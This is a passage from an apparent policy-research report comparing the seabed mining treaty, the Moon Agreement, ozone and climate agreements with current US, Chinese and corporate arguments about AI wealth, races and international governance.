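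Meanwhile, the conference gave the most valuable part of the seabed to individual states. Much of the wealth in Pardo's speech was oil and gas, which lay mainly near the coasts and which companies could already extract. The new treaty let each coastal state control the resources within 200 nautical miles of its shore, and further out in some places. This left little in the common heritage except the nodules, as Pardo complained, and nobody could extract those yet.

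### Why the United States refused

President Ronald Reagan took office in 1981 and ordered a review of the draft. His government objected to the forced sale of technology, the production limits, and payments that might go to national liberation movements. It also wanted more influence in the Authority's Council. Under the draft, a later conference could change the mining rules and bind the United States without its consent.

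Some of these objections would have mattered even if the nodules had been worth little. American officials did not want to set a precedent for international bodies running industries, redistributing the proceeds and making companies hand over technology. The size of the expected industry made the precedent look more serious.

In April 1982, 130 countries voted for the convention. The United States, Israel, Turkey and Venezuela voted against it, and 17 countries abstained, among them Britain, West Germany and the Soviet Union. In 1980 the United States had already passed the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act, which let it license American companies to mine in international waters. Several other industrial states passed similar laws. In 1983 Reagan said the United States would follow the convention's rules on navigation and other traditional uses of the sea, and claimed a 200-mile zone.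 The United States could therefore get much of what it liked in the treaty without accepting Part XI.

### How the terms changed when the riches receded

Metal prices were weak for much of the 1980s, companies found more ore on land, and the mining consortia shelved their nodule projects. In 1990 the UN Secretary-General began informal talks about revising Part XI. These talks led to the 1994 Implementing Agreement, which the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) describes as a response to developed countries' difficulties with the seabed rules.

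| | 1982 convention | 1994 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The Enterprise | States fund its first mine | States owe it no funding, and it must start through joint ventures |
| Technology | Companies must sell it to the Enterprise if it can't buy elsewhere | The Enterprise buys it on the market or gets it from partners |
| Production | A ceiling tied to nickel demand | No ceiling, but limits on subsidies |
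| Payments | Rates fixed in the treaty | The Authority sets them later, in line with mining on land |
| Council votes | No group of industrial states has a secure veto | Groups of states with major interests can block decisions |

Once expectations fell, developing countries had less to lose from the concessions, because the income they were giving up seemed decades away. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a twenty-year delay alone cuts the present value of income by 62%. Fixed rates and ceilings also looked foolish once the forecasts behind them proved wrong. Any treaty that set terms now for sharing AI revenue would face the same problem.

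The collapse of communism in Europe and the move towards free markets in many developing countries also mattered. The convention's sixtieth ratification, in November 1993, then set a deadline, because it meant the convention would take effect a year later. Almost all of the sixty were developing countries, and they faced paying for the Authority without the richest states. In terms of Fearon's account of hard bargaining, there was now less to gain from better terms and more to lose by holding out. The deadline probably explains the timing better than metal prices do, since the prospects for mining had been poor for about a decade.

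Removing the expensive promises brought in nearly all the industrial states, including Germany, Britain and Japan, but not the United States, which had objected most. The United States signed the 1994 agreement, which would have guaranteed it a seat on the Council, but the Senate has never voted on joining the convention.

### The minerals become valuable again

Demand for batteries, and Western governments' wish to depend less on China for metals, revived interest in the nodules. In 2021 the island state of Nauru, which sponsors a mining company, used a clause in the 1994 agreement to give the Authority two years to finish its rules for commercial mining. The Authority had not finished the rules when the deadline passed in 2023.

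In March 2025 the Canadian firm The Metals Company announced that its American subsidiary would apply to mine under the US law of 1980 instead. Leticia Carvalho, the Authority's secretary-general, replied that any unilateral mining would violate international law. A month later President Donald Trump ordered officials to speed up licences under the 1980 law. His administration expected seabed mining to add $300 billion to US GDP over ten years, about 0.1% of what the country would produce in that time.

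The US government has since certified the company's application to explore, the first such certification since Trump took office. Conservation groups sued over the certification in September, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). The company expects a decision on its exploration licence and mining permit by mid-December 2026, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). Its share price rose 13% in a morning on the news, although nobody has yet mined nodules commercially.

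A recent auction suggests more modest expectations. In November 2026 the United States sold its first leases for seabed minerals, in its own waters off American Samoa. *U.S. Holds Historic Deep-Sea Mining Lease Sale* (Schuler, 2026) reports high bids of $6 million for more than 31.5 million acres, or about 19 cents an acre. The price is weak evidence of what the minerals are worth, because the leases cover only exploration and *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* (Tomassoni, 2026) mentions only one bidder.

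The Authority still has no rules for commercial mining, and negotiations will continue into 2027. It has issued 31 exploration contracts, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). Many contractors are spending far less than they had planned and blame the missing rules, the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports. By July 2026, 46 countries wanted a moratorium or pause because scientists know too little about deep-sea life. The Enterprise has an interim director-general but does not operate a mine. The Authority's members still have to agree on how to share any revenue.

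American licensing has strained the system but not broken it so far. At the July meeting, the Authority's members unanimously reaffirmed that it alone may regulate mining on the international seabed. Two contractors, from Nauru and Tonga, are challenging the Authority in court over how it handles suspected breaches of their contracts. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) calls these the first contentious proceedings before the tribunal's seabed chamber.

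Rules against environmental damage may survive even where rules for sharing the minerals fail. Mathlouthi (2026), in *The plume carries no flag*, argues that customary law obliges the United States to prevent pollution and assess environmental damage, although the country never accepted the treaty's division of the minerals. Sediment from a mine would drift beyond the licensed area. But customary law provides no inspectors, and The Metals Company's turn to American law shows how easily a company can look for a friendlier regulator.

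### The Moon Agreement

In 1979 the UN adopted a treaty that also declared the Moon and its resources the common heritage of mankind. It was less detailed than Part XI. Its members promised only to set up rules for mining once it was about to become feasible, and to share the benefits fairly.

The principle was vague but still met opposition. American space enthusiasts campaigned against the agreement because they feared it would stifle private activity in space, and the United States never signed. Fewer than twenty states belong to it today, and neither Russia nor China is among them. A 2015 US law allows American companies to own what they extract in space.

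The seabed treaty was a package that also gave coastal states their 200-mile zones and protected the passage of ships and submarines through straits, so a government that disliked Part XI still had strong reasons to want the rest. The Moon Agreement, by contrast, offered little except a share of distant wealth, and few governments joined for that alone.

### Did expected wealth build the institution or spoil it?

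Odunton (2012), who then headed the Authority, credited Pardo's speech with more influence on the rule of law in the oceans than any other statement. On this view, governments created an institution before a scramble began because they expected riches. They probably would not have founded a mining authority in the 1970s without Mero's figures. But the package deal better explains why so many of them ratified the treaty.

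The legal scholar Surabhi Ranganathan is more critical. In *Ocean Floor Grab*, she argues that states and international bodies presented the seabed's economic value as a plain fact, although the law had helped create that value. She describes both national zones and international management as a "grab" of the ocean floor. In *Participatory Scope of the Common Heritage Principle* (2024), she recalls that the minerals had once seemed an "almost fairytale solution" that would supply raw materials for endless growth and give poor countries development money without conditions. Völkerrechtsblog's *From Mare Liberum to Make America Great Again* similarly argues that the promise to share the gains kept mining as the goal.

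The charge that the treaty delayed mining is weaker. Disputes over Part XI kept most industrial states out of the convention for twelve years, but they can't have held up much mining in the 1980s, because mining would have lost money then. Legal uncertainty may have discouraged some investment, as the congressman Pardo quoted had predicted, and today's contractors say it still does.

The Authority's structure supports Ranganathan's view that expected riches shaped its purpose. Its Council reserves seats for large consumers of the metals, for countries that have invested in seabed mining, and for countries that export the same metals from land. The treaty also requires the Authority to protect marine life, but it reserves no Council seats for that purpose. The Authority's members now have to decide whether anyone should mine at all.

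## Expected technology and environmental treaties

Governments negotiating over the seabed expected to share income, whereas in environmental treaties they mostly share costs, which an expected technology might reduce. The prospect of lower costs has sometimes helped governments commit to cutting pollution and sometimes given them a reason to delay.

### Substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals

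Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam because they were cheap and didn't burn. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. In 1987 about two dozen governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of CFCs by 1999.

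Nobody was selling a good substitute for many uses of CFCs when countries signed the Montreal Protocol. Chemical companies knew of promising candidates but had little reason to develop them while CFCs were cheap. The American firm DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had shelved much of its research around 1980. In 1986 it said it could produce substitutes in about five years if regulation created a market for them.

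The treaty created a market for CFC substitutes. Within months, the telephone company AT&T announced that it could clean circuit boards with a solvent made from plant oils, and DuPont promised to stop making CFCs. Governments agreed in 1990 to end CFC production by 2000, and in 1992 rich countries moved their deadline to 1996. Governments had been able to reach a modest first agreement because they expected substitutes, and they could afford stricter ones once companies had developed them.

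Expected profits also caused suspicion. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that some European producers thought American firms had secretly developed substitutes and wanted a treaty so they could take over the market.

The treaty succeeded for other reasons besides cheap substitutes. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring benefits of more than $3 trillion, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. By the same estimates, the United States would have gained even by acting alone. The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and a fund set up in 1990 paid poorer countries to switch to substitutes. China and India joined only after governments agreed to create the fund.

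According to press reports, US Interior Secretary Donald Hodel suggested in 1987 that Americans could protect themselves with hats, sunglasses and sun cream instead of relying on a treaty. Critics ridiculed the idea, partly because hats would not protect crops and fish.

### Cheaper clean energy

The International Renewable Energy Agency estimates that electricity from new large solar plants became about 90% cheaper between 2010 and 2023. Over the same period, many countries strengthened their climate pledges. In 2015 India promised to get 40% of its generating capacity from non-fossil sources by 2030. It raised the target to 50% in 2022 and reached it in 2025. China promised in 2020 to have 1,200 gigawatts of wind and solar power by 2030, and did so in 2024.

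Falling costs probably made these promises easier to make, but the promises are weak evidence of cooperation. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own target, and a country that beats its target by five or six years may have promised little more than it would have done anyway. The UN Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that even if countries kept all their pledges, the world would warm by 2.3–2.5°C, well above the agreement's goals. Costs fell partly because of earlier policies, such as German subsidies for solar panels and Chinese support for panel factories.

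The economist Scott Barrett thinks treaties should use this process more deliberately. Barrett (2022), in *Getting to Zero*, proposes agreements on technology standards for whole industries, such as a worldwide switch to electric cars, instead of limits on each country's emissions. He cites estimates that the European Union's carbon market reduced emissions by only 3.8% between 2008 and 2016. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, recommends separate but linked agreements because a single large climate treaty is hard to enforce.

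### When a breakthrough enlarges a treaty

Barrett bases his case for technology standards on a model he published in 2006. *Expectation-Driven Climate Treaties with Breakthrough Technologies* (Narita and Wagner, 2011) restates and extends that model. In the model, a new technology becomes cheaper to adopt as more countries adopt it. Electric cars may work like this, since larger sales lower the price of batteries.

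In an invented example with 100 countries, each switch to the new technology is worth 4 units to every country, including the one that switches. Switching costs 10 units if no other country has switched, and 0.1 less for each one that has. No country would switch alone, because it would pay 10 units to gain 4. Once 60 others have switched, the cost has fallen to 4, and beyond that point every remaining country gains by switching. A treaty that brings in enough countries to reach this tipping point needs no punishments.

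Narita and Wagner add that countries can't all switch at once. Those able to switch first may lose unless the rest follow, and the rest will follow only if the first movers have switched. The outcome can then depend entirely on what the first movers expect, so both optimism and pessimism tend to be self-fulfilling. Public long-term targets might help by persuading the first movers that others will follow.

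Most technologies don't become cheaper in this way, and Barrett concluded that a breakthrough in those would do little to help a treaty. Hoel and de Zeeuw (2009) reach a more hopeful result in *Can a focus on breakthrough technologies improve the performance of international environmental agreements?* by letting countries spend money on research to make the technology cheaper. In their example with 20 countries, each adoption is worth 1 unit to every country, and adopting costs 225 divided by total research spending.

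| Arrangement | Research spending | Cost of adopting | Net gain per member | Net gain per outsider | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty, but all 20 fund research | 225 | 1 | – | 7.75 | 7.75 |
| Treaty of 10 | 47 | 4.7 | 0.5 | 10 | 5.3 |
| Treaty of 16 | 60 | 3.75 | 8.5 | 16 | 10 |
| All 20 cooperate fully | 67 | 3.4 | 13.3 | – | 13.3 |

A treaty's size depends on what countries would do without it. If no country would act without a treaty, ten join. Nine countries would lose by going ahead, so if any member left, the project would end and that member would lose its small gain. An eleventh country stays out because it can enjoy the benefits without contributing.

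If the countries would pay for enough research without a treaty to make the technology worth adopting for each of them, each can expect 7.75 without one. A treaty has to give its members more than that, which takes 16 members, who get 8.5 each. If one left, the other 15 would get only about 7.25 each and would disband, so the country that left would get 7.75 instead of 8.5. In this example, a better alternative to the treaty makes the treaty larger. The members also gain by spending less on research than the countries would without an agreement.

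Unlike real countries, the countries in the model are identical, know in advance what research will achieve, and can't leave the treaty after the research is done.

### When a breakthrough shrinks a treaty

A cheaper technology can also reduce membership. In *Climate Treaties and Backstop Technologies*, Barrett (2010) considers machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. In his simulations, only three of 100 countries join a treaty that limits emissions by ordinary means. The treaty raises total emission cuts from 100 units to 106, whereas full cooperation would achieve 10,000.

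Air capture changes this because a group can agree to use it only if its members' combined benefit covers the cost. Each unit captured is worth 1 to every country. If capturing it costs 79.5, a group needs 80 members, and if one left, the rest would stop. Each member captures 10 units, for a total of 800. If the cost falls to 19.5, 20 members are enough, and they capture only 200 units. The other countries have no reason to help because the 20 will go ahead without them. The world's total gain falls from 16,400 to 16,100, although air capture is 75% cheaper.

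Combining air capture and ordinary emission cuts in one treaty can recover some of the lost benefit. At the lower cost, all 20 members then also make deep emission cuts, and the total gain from capture and cuts rises from about 26,600 under separate treaties to 64,000, compared with 580,500 under full cooperation. At the higher cost, the combined treaty fails because the required cuts are so expensive that each member would do better by leaving.

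If capturing a unit cost less than 1, every country would do it without a treaty. A small treaty, or none, can therefore mean that a technology has solved the problem, but it can also mean that a few countries are doing a fraction of what all countries could achieve together.

### Thirty years of promised technology

These models assume that the technology exists or that research will produce it. Climate negotiators have often relied on technologies that arrived late or hardly at all. *The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets* (McLaren and Markusson, 2020) divides the history of climate targets into five phases, each with its own technological promises.

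| Main summit | How negotiators framed the goal | Promised technologies | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio, 1992 | Stable levels of greenhouse gases | Nuclear power, efficiency, forests that absorb carbon | Britain's nuclear revival produced one plant |
| Kyoto, 1997 | Percentage cuts in emissions | Efficiency, cleaner fuels, capturing carbon at power stations | Carbon capture barely got beyond research facilities |
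| Copenhagen, 2009 | A maximum concentration of carbon dioxide | Carbon capture, including at plants that burn crops or wood | Companies built almost none |
| Durban, 2011, and Doha, 2012 | A total budget for emissions | Removing carbon dioxide from the air later in the century | The methods remained largely imaginary |
| Paris, 2015 | A maximum temperature | More kinds of carbon removal | Unproven at scale by 2020 |

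The promises affected policy through computer models that search for the cheapest way to meet a target and give less weight to later costs. At a discount rate of 5% a year, removing a tonne of carbon dioxide for $200 in fifty years counts as about $17 today. A model that includes this option will use it instead of any emissions cut today that costs more than about $17 a tonne, even if nobody has yet built the machines. As governments delayed and emissions rose, modellers could meet the targets only by assuming more removal later.

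McLaren and Markusson argue that each promise of future technology made existing policies look adequate and costly emissions cuts look less urgent. In one of their examples, a promise that new fossil-fuel power stations would be ready for carbon capture helped companies build them. They don't accuse scientists or politicians of deliberately delaying cuts, since many of the promises were sincere.

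Their history shows that promises and delay occurred together, but not what governments would have done without the promises. Cutting emissions was expensive and unpopular, so politicians might have found other excuses to delay. Most of the national examples are British. The history also includes little about solar and wind power, which became cheap much faster than many forecasters expected.

### Does faith in technology weaken support for action?

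Surveys suggest that people who trust technology to solve climate change are less willing to make sacrifices. *Techno-Optimism Reduces Willingness to Address Climate Change* uses answers from 23,395 people in the Netherlands to estimate that believing innovation alone is enough makes someone 18.7% less likely to be willing to give 1% of their household income. *Techno-optimistic scientists take fewer climate actions* reports a similar link among scientists. But the causation could run the other way, because someone who doesn't want to pay has a reason to believe they don't need to.

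Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning what people read. *Start making sense*, Rutjens's doctoral thesis (2012), reports four experiments he conducted with Marijn Meijers, which they published in 2014 as *Affirming belief in scientific progress reduces environmentally friendly behaviour*. In three of them, participants read a made-up news article that described science either as progressing rapidly or as too slow to solve urgent problems.

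- Forty-one students then chose products from six categories in an imaginary shop. Those who had read the optimistic article picked an average of 1.95 organic products, compared with 3.10 for the others (p = .055).
- Eighty-four people imagined running a polluting factory. Those who had read the optimistic article ran its filters 70% of the time, compared with 83% for the others. The difference disappeared among people who had first recalled an event they fully controlled.

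Meijers and Rutjens explain this by a need to see the world as orderly. If science seems to have things under control, people feel less need to take control themselves. *Compensatory control and religious beliefs* (Hoogeveen, Wagenmakers and colleagues, 2018) later tested the theory behind this explanation by repeating an influential study with 829 people in the Netherlands and the United States. Threatening people's sense of control did not increase their belief in a controlling God, and FORRT's *God and the government*, a replication database entry, records the result as a failure. This result doesn't directly refute the climate experiments, but they were small. They also had no neutral article for comparison, so the pessimistic article may have increased people's efforts instead of the optimistic one reducing them.

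News of actual progress has had mixed effects. Hornsey and Fielding (2016), in *A cautionary note about messages of hope*, gave 431 people an optimistic, pessimistic or neutral account of trends in carbon emissions. The optimistic account motivated people less than the pessimistic one. Chiancone, Chugh and colleagues (2024), in *Good news about good news*, object that participants, who were asked how the message had affected their motivation, could guess the study's purpose.

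Chiancone and colleagues quizzed 2,001 Americans about climate progress and told a random selection of them the correct answers. Most people were too pessimistic, and 92% underestimated the fall in the cost of solar power. Learning the correct answers had no detectable effect on people's concern, their support for taxes or their willingness to donate part of a possible $100 prize. However, it also seems to have done little to change how solvable they thought climate change was, so the experiment can't show what a large change in that belief would do.

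Solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight into space, is a closer parallel to a promised escape. Many scientists fear that discussing it will create *moral hazard*, the tendency of insured people to take less care. In *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024) tested this on 2,284 Americans, who each read about geoengineering, ordinary emission cuts or an unrelated topic. Reading about geoengineering had no significant effect on their support for a carbon tax, their clicks on climate petitions or their donations. The donations were real money, but each person had at most £0.45 to give.

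In *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support for Emissions Reductions*, Antoan, Chiang and colleagues (2025) also found no significant effect on support for emission cuts among 2,509 Americans. A description of geoengineering that included its risks made people more worried about warming and less confident that technology could replace the cuts. Antoan and colleagues note that in a 2019 experiment by Kaitlin Raimi and colleagues, support for cuts fell when a very optimistic description suggested that people wouldn't have to do much more, but not when the description was more moderate.

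Governments may respond to a new technology and also to how they expect others to react to it. In *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation* (Andrews, Delton and Kline, 2022), one player in each group decided whether to use geoengineering while the others decided how much to contribute to ordinary emissions cuts. The others kept contributing when geoengineering was used. The deciding players wrongly expected them to stop, so they did not use it, and everyone was worse off.

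### Cheaper compliance or no need to comply

A technology makes agreement easier when it lowers the cost of obeying the rules, as CFC substitutes did. It tends to replace agreement when governments think it will remove the need for rules. Carbon capture can do either. It lowers the cost of complying if a power station has to cut its emissions by a fixed date, but it becomes an excuse if the station is allowed to keep polluting because it might capture carbon one day.

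Even a technology that only lowers costs can give governments a reason to delay. If an emissions cut costs 100 units today and will probably cost 40 in five years, a government can expect to save 60 by waiting, which is sensible unless the five years of pollution would do more than 60 units of harm. The Montreal Protocol allowed for this by setting later deadlines that applied whether or not the substitutes arrived. This gave companies time to develop them while committing governments in advance.

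An agreement on AI would restrain the same technology that is expected to bring the benefits. DuPont could sell substitutes for CFCs, but a company that stopped developing its most advanced AI would have no equally valuable product to sell instead. Complying with a pause therefore means giving up more when the expected benefits are greater, as in Bostrom's and Jones's models.

Other inventions could still make a restraint agreement easier to accept, as the CFC substitutes did. Examples are equipment that would let inspectors check how a data centre was being used without exposing commercial secrets, and safety methods that would barely reduce a system's usefulness. If governments expected these soon, they could agree now on rules that took effect later.

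The hope that future AI will solve AI's safety problems is more like the promise of carbon removal. In 2023, for example, the AI company OpenAI announced a plan to build an automated researcher that would work on keeping more powerful systems under control. A government that relied on such help would have to let companies build more capable systems before knowing whether the help would come. If carbon removal disappoints, countries can still cut their emissions, though by then they will have done more damage, but they might not be able to recover from losing control of an advanced AI system.

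Countries outside the agreement are also a greater problem for an AI treaty than for an environmental one. In Barrett's and Hoel and de Zeeuw's models, outsiders benefit without contributing, but they don't threaten the members. A country outside an AI agreement could use the pause to overtake the members. Emissions cuts by three countries help even if 97 others do nothing, but three countries that paused AI development would gain little safety if a fourth could build the same systems.

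## How governments and companies use forecasts of AI abundance

Since 2023, politicians and executives have used the promise of AI wealth to argue for international safety rules, deregulation, beating China and helping poor countries catch up. Their speeches show which arguments they expect to persuade people, but their concessions, spending and bans are usually better evidence of what they want.

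### American promises of a golden age

President Joe Biden's administration presented safety as a condition for getting AI's benefits. In an October 2023 executive order, Biden wrote that realising AI's "myriad benefits" would require reducing its risks. His officials also restricted China's access to advanced chips. In *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, Werbach (2025) thinks these officials saw AI as a race that the United States could lead but not necessarily win.

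President Donald Trump's administration has used the same promise to argue against regulation. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told an international AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about opportunity instead of safety. He said the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". He invited other countries to work with the United States, but warned that heavy regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.

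*Winning the Race*, the US AI Action Plan of July 2025, promises that winning will bring "a new golden age of human flourishing", which makes the wealth from AI a reward for national victory. The plan also calls for selling American chips, models and software to friendly countries. David Sacks, then Trump's chief AI adviser, said that winning meant the world would run on American technology instead of China's. Other countries would then get access to AI, but as customers, on terms that the United States could change.

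Trump has since put the stakes more bluntly, in a statement quoted by Rendall and colleagues, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In November 2026 he told leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) group in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had bad elements that needed careful management. He also promised to oppose regulation, though reports differ on which kind. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) reports that he opposed "robust" regulation, while Castillo and Kurtenbach's *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (2026) gives the word as "globalist". If he said "globalist", his promise did not rule out strong rules made in Washington.

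### China's offer to share

Three days after Trump's plan came out, Premier Li Qiang presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai. He warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai. In these documents, the Chinese government calls AI an international public good, uses the wealth it promises as an argument for sharing, and offers to help developing countries with infrastructure and training.

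Sharing would also suit China, which cannot buy the best American chips and so would gain from a general rule against restricting technology. An organisation in Shanghai would give it more influence over standards. President Xi Jinping repeated the call for openness in Shenzhen, where he described AI and the digital economy as "the engines of innovation-driven growth". He also offered $20 million, less than one cent per person in APEC's 21 economies, for APEC cooperation in several areas, including digital technology.

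China's free AI models are a more substantial contribution. Werbach notes that DeepSeek and other leading Chinese developers publish models that anyone can download and run. Other countries can use these models without China's permission, though releasing them also wins Chinese companies users abroad.

At home, China's government has promised growth from using AI widely more than from being first to build superintelligence. Its AI+ Initiative of August 2025 aims for 70% adoption of smart devices, AI agents and similar applications by 2027, and 90% by 2030. The initiative does not mention AGI, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, and China's main planning body compares AI to electricity and the steam engine. The five-year plan of March 2026 mentions exploring paths to general AI, but cautiously.

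If Chinese leaders expect most of the wealth to come gradually, from factories and hospitals using AI, mutual caution should be easier to sustain, as in the model by Abraham and colleagues. But public plans may not reveal military priorities. Werbach also points out that the AI+ documents call AI "a new focus of international competition", and that Xi has urged the country to take the lead.

### Summits, the United Nations and the countries left out

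At the first international AI summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration acknowledging that AI offered enormous opportunities and could cause catastrophic harm. In Paris in February 2025, about sixty countries signed a statement on making AI inclusive and sustainable, but the United States and Britain refused. In New Delhi in February 2026, more than 80 countries, including the United States, Britain and China, endorsed a declaration about spreading AI's benefits.

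The New Delhi declaration contains only voluntary commitments, so governments gave up nothing by signing. The number of signatures has also grown partly because more countries were invited, since the British hosts of the earlier summit had invited only a small group.

United Nations members have also agreed easily about benefits. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted two resolutions without a vote, one drafted by the United States on safe AI for development and one by China on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. Members began to disagree when they created institutions. In August 2025 the Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with the first meeting planned for Geneva in July 2026. A month later Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies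 to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI".

The panel can only assess evidence, and the dialogue can't impose rules on anyone. But the United States still voted against the panel's membership in February 2026, when the Assembly approved it 117 to 2. An administration that objects to a panel that can't slow AI down is probably worried about more than delay. It may fear that the panel will become more powerful later, or that China will gain influence through it.

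The governments of many poorer countries fear that the wealth from AI will go elsewhere. In 2024 a UN advisory body examined seven international AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries belonged to all of them, while 118 belonged to none. The UN's trade and development agency estimated in 2025 that the AI market could reach $4.8 trillion by 2033, but warned that a few countries and companies might keep most of the gains. For these governments, a high forecast is a reason to demand computing power, training and a say in the rules. African governments meeting in Kigali in April 2025 proposed a $60 billion AI fund for the continent.

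Such governments ask for access far more often than for a slowdown, probably because they still hope for a share of the gains.

### What company leaders conclude from abundance

Leaders of the main Western AI companies all promise plenty, but they draw different conclusions from it.

| Leader | What he promises | What he has argued for | What the promise mainly supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | "Massive prosperity" and very cheap intelligence | In 2023, an international inspectorate for superintelligence; later, more data centres and fewer restrictions | At first sharing, later speed and national victory |
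| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years | Democracies should get ahead and then offer other countries the benefits | Victory for a coalition, followed by sharing |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | A personal superintelligence for everyone | Measures that speed up American innovation and slow rivals | Speed and national victory |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | "Radical abundance" | International research and inspection, and fair distribution | Sharing |
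| Elon Musk, xAI | A "universal high income" | In 2023, a pause; since then, rapid building of AI and robots | Speed |

Amodei's proposal is the closest to a bargain between states. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposes that a group of democracies develop AI quickly while denying rivals key chips. Countries that supported the group would share in the benefits, and those that resisted would face its stronger military. He therefore uses expected wealth as an inducement, but only after one side has won. A rival that didn't trust the winner to offer fair terms would have good reason to keep racing.

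Altman's *The Intelligence Age* (2024) argues for building more data centres and energy supply, because without enough of them AI would become "a very limited resource that wars get fought over" and mostly a tool for the rich. This follows the hopeful view that abundance removes a cause of conflict, but it covers only conflict over access to AI, not conflict caused by fear of a stronger rival.

Companies' actions are more revealing in some cases. Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in March 2023, the month he registered xAI. Altman asked the US Senate for a licensing agency in 2023, but two years later told senators that requiring government approval before releasing a model would be disastrous. He may have changed his mind, but the later position also suits a company trying to release products quickly. In 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to Chinese-owned companies. An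 executive told the Financial Times that this would cost it revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, which suggests the company believes at least part of its argument about China, although chip controls also hold back its Chinese competitors.

### How the race story reached Washington

Talk of an AI race between the United States and China spread in Washington after 2017, when China's government announced that it aimed to be a world leader in AI by 2030. Companies soon used the idea of a race to ask for favourable treatment, according to an account in Transformer, a publication about AI policy, that draws on a paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues. In 2017 Altman told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money. One official concluded that this was only a sales pitch. In 2018 Zuckerberg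 told senators that restricting innovations such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones.

The argument also helped people who wanted a stronger military or tighter export controls. In 2021 a national commission led by former Google chief Eric Schmidt, with many members from the industry, warned about China and recommended spending five times as much on military AI. The Pentagon's annual request for AI funding rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Defence contractors such as Palantir and Scale AI campaigned for that increase and won large contracts.

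Researchers worried about AI catastrophe then brought a stronger forecast into government, that AGI could arrive soon and suddenly and that whoever built it first might gain a decisive strategic advantage. Some of the people behind the 2022 chip controls came from organisations funded by Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes. In November 2024 a commission advising Congress on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

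Companies have since used the race with China to oppose regulation. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website claiming that a proposed California AI safety law would let China take the lead. In its submission on the US government's AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentions China more than 30 times and cites the rivalry to support requests such as looser copyright rules for training data. Fear has played a larger part in this history than abundance, which advocates mention mainly to show how much the loser of the race would miss.

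Transformer's account shows that companies profited from the story, but not that they invented it. Chinese leaders did announce the 2030 goal, and the heads of DeepSeek and other Chinese companies say they are pursuing AGI. Patricia Kim argues in Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?* that the rivalry is "real and consequential", though she worries more about terrorists and rogue states. Profiting from a forecast doesn't prove insincerity either. Leopold Aschenbrenner started an investment fund after publishing his forecast of a race to AGI, but someone who believed the forecast might do the same.

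Commercial interest also doesn't fully explain why companies that all want America to win recommend opposite policies. Anthropic says America should win by denying China advanced chips, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, says it should win by selling American technology to the world. Each company's interest may explain its choice, but both appeal to the same goal, so the goal alone is no reason to prefer either policy. The catastrophe researchers had little to gain financially from chip controls. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving.

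A shortage of advanced chips may explain why China does not appear to be racing. Transformer notes that Chinese developers invest far less than American ones and concentrate on efficiency and practical uses. But they also have fewer advanced chips. If the shortage explains their choices, China might race harder once it had enough chips.

The story of an AI race may still be making cooperation harder. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai when Trump's AI Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant at a meeting there pointed to its opening line, which describes a race for "global dominance", and said it made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. This is one person's account, but it describes a plausible way for the race to become real, because hawks in each government can quote hawks in the other.

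### Do words change whether people cooperate?

*The Name of the Game* (2004), by Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross, describes the best-known experiment on this question, though it did not involve AI. Stanford students played a prisoner's dilemma with identical rules and payoffs, but the researchers told some that it was the "Community Game" and others that it was the "Wall Street Game". About two thirds of the first group cooperated in the opening round, compared with about one third of the second.

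Tore Ellingsen and colleagues (2012) found that a similar difference between labels disappeared when the players moved one after the other instead of at the same time. The label therefore seems to affect what players expect of each other more than how much they want to cooperate. If the same is true of AI, talk of a race does harm mainly by convincing each government that the other is racing. Ways to check what a rival is doing would then reduce the harm, even if politicians kept talking about a race.

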